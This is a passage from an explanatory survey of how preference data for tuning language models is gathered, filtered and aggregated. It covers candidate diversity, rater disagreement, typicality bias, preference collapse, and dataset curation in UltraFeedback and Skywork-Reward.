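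Supervised fine-tuning with varied candidates reached win rates of 55 to 78%, and GRPO reached 55 to 88%, higher than with the other candidates in every case. Prompt steering was less reliable. When the researchers steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B towards survival values, varied candidates gave a win rate of 43%, while the answers from 21 models gave 49%.

The DPO comparison is cleaner than the GRPO one. In six of the eight GRPO settings, the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker with varied candidates than with candidates from 21 models, which may explain some of the larger change. The researchers had raised the penalty for the 21-model candidates because models otherwise collapsed, in some cases answering "no" to almost everything.

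GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results. This kept the standard the same across the three sets of candidates but, as with preference leakage, may have inflated the win rates. On 120 comparisons the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one. The experiment shows that varied candidates make a consistent preference much easier to learn. It didn't test whether people with those values would prefer the resulting model, and it covered only two of the many ways people's values differ.

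### Building Community Alignment

The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidate answers. Each conversation ran for two to four turns. In the first turn, people chose among three varied answers and Llama's default. In later turns, all four answers were varied. People started with prompts from a fixed list and then wrote their own.

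The instructions told raters to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation of the choice. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people rated the same candidates, which shows how much they disagreed. To catch careless raters, the researchers included tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt, and they removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks.

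Raters could still choose only from the answers Llama generated when asked for diversity, so training a later Llama model on the data would still create a feedback loop. Llama also wrote the fixed list of prompts, under instructions to avoid subjects such as emotional health and politics, so the list probably had nothing like the bereaved user's message. Raters could still bring up such subjects themselves.

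### How alike models' answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, and had 25 models each answer 100 of them, 50 times per question. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

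Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automated scores match people's ratings of such answers. For 50 of the questions, 25 people rated each answer and 25 compared each pair, giving 31,250 judgments in all. They compared the average human rating with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. All three kinds of scores matched the human ratings less closely on answers of similar quality and on answers that people disagreed about.

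Some of that drop would appear with any judge. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both have a variance of 1. The score's correlation with quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality has a variance of only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are no larger. The drop still matters for training, because tuning exaggerates even small, arbitrary gaps between the scores of equally good answers.

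*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed some of the original answers and concluded that the similarity figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.11. Almost any two answers on the same topic would score higher. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* states that this figure is only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

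As a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That share is above the stricter baseline, which indicates some convergence, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

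They also rejected the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers were still highly concentrated. If raters had compared two of these metaphors picked at random, both would have used a river about 81% of the time.

Neither study has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might converge on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the evidence does not settle whether the hivemind is real.

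They found that rewording the prompt raises measured variety. They tried five rewordings with 15 models and 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, the answers spread over the equivalent of 120 independent directions, up from 44. Among answers that a language model could sort by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not check the quality of the answers.

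The missing human baseline matters less for preference data than for claims about human creativity, because candidates need to include the answers people would choose, whether or not people would write equally varied answers themselves. The Community Alignment survey compared models with people's choices directly. The re-analysis still gives developers a reason not to select candidates by embedding similarity alone. Two replies to the bereaved user could be very similar by that measure and yet differ on religion, the one thing that matters to the rater.

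### Raters' taste for the familiar

Even when the candidates differ, raters may favour the more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. In their model, the score that raters' choices imply is

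r(answer) = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

plus a noise term. The base model is one that has only learned to continue text, so its probabilities are a rough measure of how conventional an answer is. A positive α means that raters reward familiarity itself.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so any difference in helpfulness had to come from something else. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. If two answers are equally good but one uses words that are, on average, twice as probable, then at α = 0.57 that answer scores 0.40 higher and would win about 60% of the time under Bradley-Terry.

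Tuning then amplifies the bias. Under the best policy for the usual training objective, an answer's probability is proportional to

(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Suppose the base model gives the bereaved user a secular reply 80% of the time and a religious one 20% of the time, and people think the two are equally good. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds of a secular reply rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and the religious reply's share falls to 6%.

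The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whose magnitude grows with the answer's length. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case some of the measured bias is a fair judgment of quality.

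Typicality bias can't be the only cause of narrow answers. Jang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B became much worse at matching a requested distribution after tuning that its developer describes as supervised, with no reinforcement learning from preferences. Narrowing isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the dataset.

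Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which works through the prompt. The user asks for five answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer. A model asked for a joke about coffee will most likely give a very common one, whereas its most likely response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

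Asking for several answers at once may matter more for diversity than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request to list all the answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers within 100 attempts with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. Negatively correlated sampling doesn't ask for probabilities either.

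Developers can also use such prompts to generate candidates for preference data, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists verbalized sampling among the methods for that stage. But varied candidates do not change raters' preference for familiar answers. They may give it more influence, because more pairs will set a conventional answer against an unusual one. Developers could remove the bias by offering raters pairs of equally predictable answers, but this would also rule out many of the contrasts that varied candidates are meant to provide. They could instead subtract an estimate of the familiarity bonus from the reward, though this would also penalise answers that are predictable because they are clear.

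## Disagreement between raters and how training removes it

Raters often disagree, even when the candidate responses are meaningfully different. A split vote may mean somebody made a mistake, the request was unclear, or people want different things. Standard training treats all of these cases alike and usually turns the split into a single winner.

### Four reasons for a split vote

Suppose a user asks for 15% of 80 and gets two answers, 12 and 15. A rater who prefers 15 has made an error and would probably change the label after a second look.

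*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples of disagreements between raters that have other causes. In one, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters disagreed because the request allows both readings, and a clarifying question would settle which one the user meant.

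Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. This is a difference of taste, so more careful raters would still disagree, but each could get an answer of the length they prefer.

A third user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed some methods. Disagreement over these answers looks like a difference of values, which is harder to accommodate. People who object to the list may think nobody should receive it, so giving each user the answer they prefer would not satisfy them.

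To find out how common such splits are, Zhang and colleagues used two datasets that kept each rater's verdict. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, with four raters comparing the answers in each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five raters scoring each answer from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs on which everyone saw at most a slight difference, the team found that raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes. These were the most common, and a pair could have several:

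| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that errors explain only a minority of it. These shares are rough because the team built the categories from 100 pairs per dataset and checked them on 50 more, where three readers agreed only moderately about the causes. The team also read only disputed pairs. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a reader looking for the cause of a disagreement can often point to length. Applying the same categories to pairs on which raters agreed would show how much length contributes.

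### Telling disagreement from noise

The number of split votes is weak evidence by itself that raters have different preferences. If everyone preferred A but each rater picked the wrong answer 10% of the time, four raters would split on 34% of pairs, not far below the 39% in MultiPref. How the votes split is better evidence. Such errors would produce a two-two tie on only 5% of pairs, while an evenly divided population would produce one on 37.5%. The strength of raters' preferences also helps. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, which is hard to explain as guessing between nearly equal answers.

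Asking the same people again tests more directly whether they disagree or just choose noisily. In the earlier 60/40 example, one round of labels could not separate noisy choosers from two fixed camps, because two different people agree 52% of the time in either case (0.6² + 0.4²). A second round can separate them, since noisy choosers agree with their own earlier choices only 52% of the time, while members of a fixed camp always do. In general, the more people agree with themselves than with each other, the more their disagreement reflects stable differences in preference.

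Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels would fail such a test. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In two datasets, they looked for cases where one rater had scored very similar items twice on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

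In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. The team judged that 25 of these reflected no preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. One person, for example, scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The team chose these cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings reflect no preference. The main results also don't compare how much each rater's scores vary with how much raters differ from one another, which would show how much of the disagreement is real. Both datasets also use scores, and a person whose scores vary may still choose reliably between two answers placed side by side.

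Unstable labels don't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale itself, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. If so, filtering for consistency would remove raters who distinguish degrees of harm and keep those who don't. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

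Asking raters the same question again can also miss ambiguity in the instructions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently and still disagree with the other. They might agree if the instructions said which was meant. Finding this out requires asking raters how they understood the task, or checking whether clearer instructions reduce their disagreement.

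### Majority labels and single scores

Many datasets don't record disagreement between raters, because developers combine several raters' verdicts into one label by majority vote. A three-to-two vote then looks the same as a five-to-none vote. This exaggerates whatever majority exists. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of five produces the label A 68% of the time, and a panel of 25 does so 85% of the time. Hiring more raters per pair, which is meant to make the labels more accurate, therefore makes the minority less visible.

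Keeping every vote avoids this exaggeration, but a reward model still has to give each answer a single score for all raters. Suppose 60% of people score a short answer 2 points above a long one, and 40% score the long one 2 points above the short one. Under Bradley-Terry, each person picks their favourite 88% of the time, so the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58%, of all comparisons. The reward model fits this with a gap of about 0.3. It would learn the same gap if everyone were nearly indifferent but slightly favoured the short answer, so a small gap can hide strong disagreement.

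In practice, reward models still produce sizable score gaps on disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained several on the two datasets. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's label made the models less confident in general, but no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones.

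AI judges showed the same pattern. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner on 73% of the pairs where raters agreed and on 76% of the pairs where they were strongly divided. Naming a winner is not always a mistake, since one side usually has more support. But on disputed pairs the judge tended to favour certain kinds of answer. Where raters divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, it favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who trained on these verdicts would settle a disagreement about safety without having examined it.

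### Preference collapse in one round

Tuning can remove a minority's answer even if the reward model represents everyone's votes correctly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 1, and looking only at two answers A and B, the best policy gives A the share

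start(A) × pref(A) / [start(A) × pref(A) + start(B) × pref(B)]

where start is how often the starting model writes each answer and pref is the share of people who prefer it. Suppose the starting model writes A 90% of the time and B 10%, and people prefer A by 60 to 40. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, so the tuned model writes A 0.54/0.58, or 93%, of the time. The starting model already wrote B too rarely for the 40% who prefer it, and tuning makes B rarer still.

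The formula reproduces people's preferences only if the starting model writes both answers equally often. A weaker penalty makes the result more extreme:

| Starting share of A | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |

With β = 1, the answer most people prefer can also remain rare. If the model starts out writing A 10% of the time, it writes A only 14% of the time after tuning, although most people prefer it. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out writing A 90% of the time, the tuned model writes the other answer only once in 500 attempts, although 40% of people prefer it. This near-disappearance of a minority's preferred answer is called preference collapse, and DPO can cause it too.

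Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided starting models are by generating two answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. This makes the finding less alarming, because a short answer and a long one may express the same opinion, so a model can almost stop producing one exact text and still express that opinion in other words.

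Their remedy changes the penalty. The policy maximizes

average of [r(answer) − log π(answer)]

where π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer. The second term rewards variety, and the starting model no longer appears. To see what this achieves, let π* be the policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r), which is the policy that matches Bradley-Terry preferences. Then r equals log π* plus a constant, and the objective becomes

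constant − KL(π, π*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. In the 60/40 example, π* produces A 60% of the time, whatever the starting share.

This is hard to do with language because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model has never learned to score them. When the team trained OPT-1.3B this way, it produced unreadable text. They therefore kept the ordinary penalty for answers to which the starting model gives low probability, and used the matching term only for the rest.

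They used KL divergence to compare the tuned model's relative probabilities for two answers with the reward model's preferences. For Llama 2 7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 with standard training to 1.57 with the matching term, and for OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The gain depended on the settings, and for Llama at β = 0.1 it was only 13%.

Along with the improvement, average length in the Llama comparison rose from 108 tokens to 254, and the measured variety of the output fell, even though the added term should increase variety. The comparison also used a reward model rather than people, so any minority preferences that the reward model had already lost were still missing.

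Matching individual texts also has a limit. Suppose people like ten replies to a bereaved user equally well, and nine are secular and one is religious. Perfect matching gives each reply 10% of the output, so 90% of the output is secular. That share reflects how many ways there are to word a secular reply, not how many people want one.

### Whether judges can represent disagreement

A judge could avoid some of these losses by reporting that 60% of people would prefer A instead of choosing A. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models estimate such shares. It compared 60 configurations, varying the model's size, how it reasoned, whether it saw examples, and whether it stated a percentage or gave ten separate answers. The tasks were spotting hate speech, labelling emotions, and choosing between chatbot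 answers from HelpSteer2.

On items that strongly divided people, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics, estimated the split better than ordinary chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because asking ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their estimates in about 70% of comparisons. In 40 examples that researchers read, the reasoning-trained models usually assumed that everybody would apply the instructions the same way, while the chat models considered how people's backgrounds might differ.

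For chatbot preferences, the case against reasoning training is weaker than the headline suggests. Without examples in the prompt, estimates for the divisive pairs were off by an average of 27 percentage points for chat models that answered at once, 20 for chat models that reasoned step by step, and 24 for reasoning-trained models. All three did worse than a judge that always guessed 50%, which would have been at most 17 points off because the pairs were chosen so that between a third and a half of raters dissented.

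Small models fine-tuned on human votes were off by only 9 to 11 points on the same pairs, but they may have done this by guessing near the middle every time. On randomly chosen pairs, their predictions of which ones would divide raters had almost no correlation with the actual splits (0.00 and 0.02). Even the best language model reached only 0.23. These correlations are low partly because three to five votes give a poor estimate of how divided people are.

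Results for emotion labels are similar. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The spread of a model's answers correlated only weakly with the spread of human labels (0.20 to 0.24). A smaller model fine-tuned on human labels reached 0.47, although it may have seen some of the same comments in training.

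Comparing different models with one another gives a more favourable result. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models, three doctoral students (the authors themselves) and 165 crowdworkers classify texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between models and people.

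This is good evidence that a panel of models can flag ambiguity, and a developer could use those flags to decide where raters need better instructions. It is less relevant to taste and values, because the models and students were all applying a written definition, not saying what they liked. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions, so a panel could agree on the necklace answer even though the public is divided.

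Developers usually check a judge by how often it agrees with the majority label, which is a poor test of whether its labels preserve disagreement between raters. If people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 on every pair, a judge that always picks A agrees with the majority 100% of the time, but its labels contain no trace of the minority. A judge that picks A 60% of the time records the split correctly, yet agrees with the majority only 60% of the time. Comparing the judge with individual raters instead doesn't help, because always picking A matches a random rater 60% of the time, while picking in proportion matches one 52% of the time.

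Experiments confirm that predicting the majority and predicting the split are different skills. Ni and colleagues found that stating a percentage estimated the split better in 98% of comparisons on divisive items, but giving ten separate answers predicted the majority label better. A fairer test scores the judge's stated probability. Scored with the training error for reward models, a judge that gives A 60% averages 0.67 in the example above, and one that gives A 99% averages 1.85. Lower is better, so this test favours the judge that reports the split.

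### Training that keeps the split

The simplest step is to keep and publish each rater's label. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends this for all preference datasets and argues that legitimate disagreement is worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). The first release of HelpSteer2 gave only average scores, and a later one added the individual ratings.

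A distributional reward model can learn how much opinions of an answer vary. Zhang and colleagues gave each answer an average score and a variance instead of a single number, so the difference between two answers' scores follows a bell curve. They treated a difference within half a point of zero as a tie and a difference of 1.5 points or more as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, about 90% of people call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% do, while 31% strongly prefer the first answer and 31% strongly prefer the second. A single-score reward model would treat the two cases as identical.

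To test these models, the team measured how often a pair that raters strongly disputed received a higher disagreement score than a pair they agreed on. Ordinary reward models did so 40 to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The new model reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual raters' choices as well as the ordinary models did. Another version, which predicted the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These gains are modest, and a developer who relied on the disagreement scores would still miss many disputes.

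The team used the second version to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Of the 50 prompts that version ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. The team did not use either model to tune a policy, so it is unclear whether users would notice a difference.

Variance shows that people disagree, but not who prefers what. Group-specific reward models keep that information by fitting separate scores for each group, which the developer then has to combine. Suppose 60% of people score a short answer at 1 and a long one at −1, 40% do the reverse, and everyone scores a medium answer at 0.1. The short answer has the highest average, at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, a method Xu and colleagues cite, would choose the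 medium answer because neither group scores it below 0.1.

This comparison needs absolute scores, which preference pairs don't provide. Bradley-Terry uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores fits that group's votes equally well and can change which group looks worst served. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much a group loses compared with a model tuned for that group alone, so that added constants cancel. In the example, the minority loses 2 points with the short answer, while each group loses 0.9 with the medium answer. The developer still has to decide which groups to recognize. Bradley-Terry also gives smaller score gaps to a group whose members choose less consistently, so its losses may look smaller than they are.

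### Whose preference a single answer should follow

Preserving the split in the data still leaves open what the model should say to a particular user. If 60% of users prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the model has no information about the user, always answering A gives 60% of users what they want. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives only 52% what they want, because many users get the answer the other group prefers. If average satisfaction is the only criterion, preference collapse is the better policy.

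The case for matching needs another reason, such as fairness to the minority or the effect on later data. Raters can't vote for an answer that the model has stopped writing, but developers can address this by varying the candidates that raters see, without giving ordinary users randomly chosen answers.

When disagreement is a matter of taste, it is usually better to find out what the user wants. People who prefer short answers and people who prefer long ones can each ask for what they want, and the model can satisfy both. When a request is ambiguous, the model can ask a clarifying question. But current judges may discourage such questions. In WildBench, when one model asked for clarification and others answered directly, the clarifying response lost in five cases out of six.

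When raters disagree about values, a developer can't always accommodate both sides, since a chatbot can't both refuse a request and comply with it. Xu and colleagues compare the situation to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and also publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer could adopt one rule about disciplining pets, for example, and keep a record of who objected and why. The minority would still get an answer it dislikes, but whoever trains the next model could see that the question had been disputed.

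## Which comparisons are kept and who is asked

A preference dataset can only preserve a disagreement if it keeps the pair that people disagreed about. Teams that build these datasets remove many pairs, including ties and pairs their raters can't decide on, and delete labels that look wrong. They also choose whom to ask. These choices can remove mistakes, but also preferences that only some people hold.

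### How UltraFeedback turned scores into pairs

UltraFeedback, which first appeared in 2023, is an early example of preference data labelled entirely by a model. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. They mixed weak and strong models from the same families so that a family's style would not always go with good or bad answers. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it would have judged its own answer on about 24% of prompts (4/17) if every model was equally likely to be drawn.

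To train a reward model on these scores, the team averaged the four criteria. Suppose answer A to the landlord question gets 5 for truthfulness and honesty but 3 for the other two criteria, and answer B gets the reverse. Both average 4, so neither wins, although a reader who cares most about accuracy would prefer A. If GPT-4 had given B one more point for honesty, B would have averaged 4.25 and won. The label would then be the same as for a 5 against a 1, unless the developer also kept the size of the gap.

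Four answers per prompt make six pairs, or 383,802 for the whole dataset. Cui and colleagues count 340,025. The missing 11% are probably exact ties, which would be common because averages of four whole-number scores can take only 17 values. The version that keeps the best answer and a random worse one has one pair per prompt. It can record a near-tie as a clear win, and it leaves out every comparison between the second-best answer and the third.

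The labels were still useful. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with people's choices on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human preference data to the training set raised this to 71.0%.

### The same verdicts in later datasets

UltraFeedback later became one of eight sources for Preference 700K, a collection of about 700,000 pairs. Other researchers used that collection to train a reward model called ArmoRM. ArmoRM then labelled much of Magpie, a series of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the pair.

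In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 81,973 pairs for the company Skywork AI. ArmoRM had chosen the labels for 59,539 of them, or 73%. A cleaned version became the starting point for Skywork's much larger 2025 collection, which also drew on Preference 700K.

GPT-4's verdicts from 2023 could therefore influence a 2025 reward model directly and through ArmoRM. By the swap test, a different judge in 2023 would have changed some of the later data, but nobody has measured how much. Each team also added new data and filtered the old, which would have weakened GPT-4's influence. This chain could also carry errors into several datasets that look independent, so agreement between reward models trained on them is weaker evidence than it seems.

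The 2024 Skywork team noticed that the reward model ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, which they attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. They subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model until the order matched their expectations. They then kept the top 30% of mathematics and coding pairs but only the top 10% of everything else. Mathematics made up half of the resulting Magpie selection, while creative writing, where tastes differ more, made up 1.3%.

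For a set of safety prompts designed to trick models, the team kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already got right. Training on these pairs raised the reward model's safety scores and barely lowered its other scores, whereas training on the full set had made it worse overall. But this filter also removes any pairs that could have corrected the earlier version's mistakes.

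### Forty million pairs, filtered by agreement

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for their reward model's mistakes. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. More than 99% of the pairs included prompts or answers written by models, and over 95% were in English.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair by its task, how objective the choice was and how controversial it was, and wrote a guideline for judging it. Human annotators checked and labelled some of the pairs by these guidelines, with help from search engines and AI tools. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For pairs it got wrong, the team retrieved similar unlabelled pairs and had a group of language models label them, with examples of human verdicts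 in the prompt.

The number of new pairs depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice. If p was 0.5 or lower, the team retrieved eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which meant four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. After eight rounds, the reward model had received many more examples of the kinds of pairs it predicted poorly.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone, to stand in for human judgment. A pair could stay if its original label matched this model's preference and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

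These filters favour preferences that many people share. The annotators worked first on pairs marked as objective and uncontroversial, and the team discarded a pair if the annotator could not decide which answer was better. Many of the discarded pairs probably contained little useful information. In some, both answers were requests to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording. But an annotator may also be unable to decide because the answers suit different people, and the team's rule discards those pairs too.

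Fewer than 20 human annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. These labels trained a reward model, through which the annotators influenced which of tens of millions of pairs were kept. The annotators followed guidelines written for each pair rather than simply choosing what they liked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels more consistent but may not fully capture minority preferences.

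In early experiments, which the team describes as under-studied, reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. Removing conflicting labels may therefore help a model that gives each answer a single score. The conflicting labels would be more useful to a model that was also given each rater's group.

The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs instead of leaving them out. This is sensible if the label was a mistake, but if it recorded a minority's taste, reversing it turns a vote against the majority into a vote for it. People who checked pairs that the filters had marked for reversal agreed with the new label 92% of the time. If that rate held for all 14 million discarded pairs, the checkers would disagree with about 1.1 million of the reversed labels.

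### What the benchmark gains can show

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times larger. Adding the reversed pairs raised the average to 88.6%.

Experiments on an earlier, smaller version of the data suggest that the human labels mattered most. After eight rounds, Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on the same accumulated data with different kinds of curation:

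| Curation | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Human-guided filtering | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering plus reversed labels | 83.0 |

The gains extended to questions without right answers. On one benchmark of 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous chatbots, the 8B model matched 77.3% of votes, compared with 64.2% for the earlier leader. This is good evidence that curation did not pull the reward model away from what most people choose. The model also became much less likely to pick a worse answer because of its style.

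But these benchmarks mostly count how often a model picks the answer marked as better. Like the usual check on AI judges, they reward a model for always siding with the majority, so removing every minority vote from the training data may not lower its score.

The tests may also contain few disputed pairs. Liu and colleagues read several test sets and found that most pairs had a strong preference signal, which they suspect helps explain why training on clear preferences raised the scores so much. The curated data and the benchmarks therefore both favour clear preferences, so a model could do very well on them and still be unreliable on the pairs the team threw out.

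RewardBench 2, one of the seven benchmarks, includes a category that comes closer to testing this. Its questions have several equally correct answers, and a good reward model should not strongly prefer one correct answer to another. The 8B Skywork model scored 81.2% in this category, while the earlier leader, which it beat overall, scored 86.2%. This shows that a model can have a better average score but be worse at recognising ties. It doesn't show that curation suppressed a minority's views, because the questions concern facts rather than tastes.

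The team also had people without AI tools relabel the human-verified pairs, and the results suggest that mistakes are hard to separate from dissent. The new labels matched the originals on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while AI judges that saw similar human-labelled examples matched 93% and 84%. The judges may have been more accurate than the people on objective pairs, but their higher match on subjective pairs may only mean that they were good at imitating the first annotators, whose tastes other people didn't always share.

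### When a model decides which human labels are wrong

A more direct way to clean a dataset is to look for human labels that seem wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does this for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Its training set has 160,800 pairs.

The team measured how well each label fitted the labels on similar prompts. They asked Qwen3.5-9B which answer the human had chosen, then asked again after showing it one similar pair with its label. They repeated this with 15 neighbours and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the human's choice. They then sent the 8,500 pairs whose changes were most unusual compared with those of the pairs around them to a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed it each pair beside the neighbour that had most reduced Qwen's confidence in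 that pair's label.

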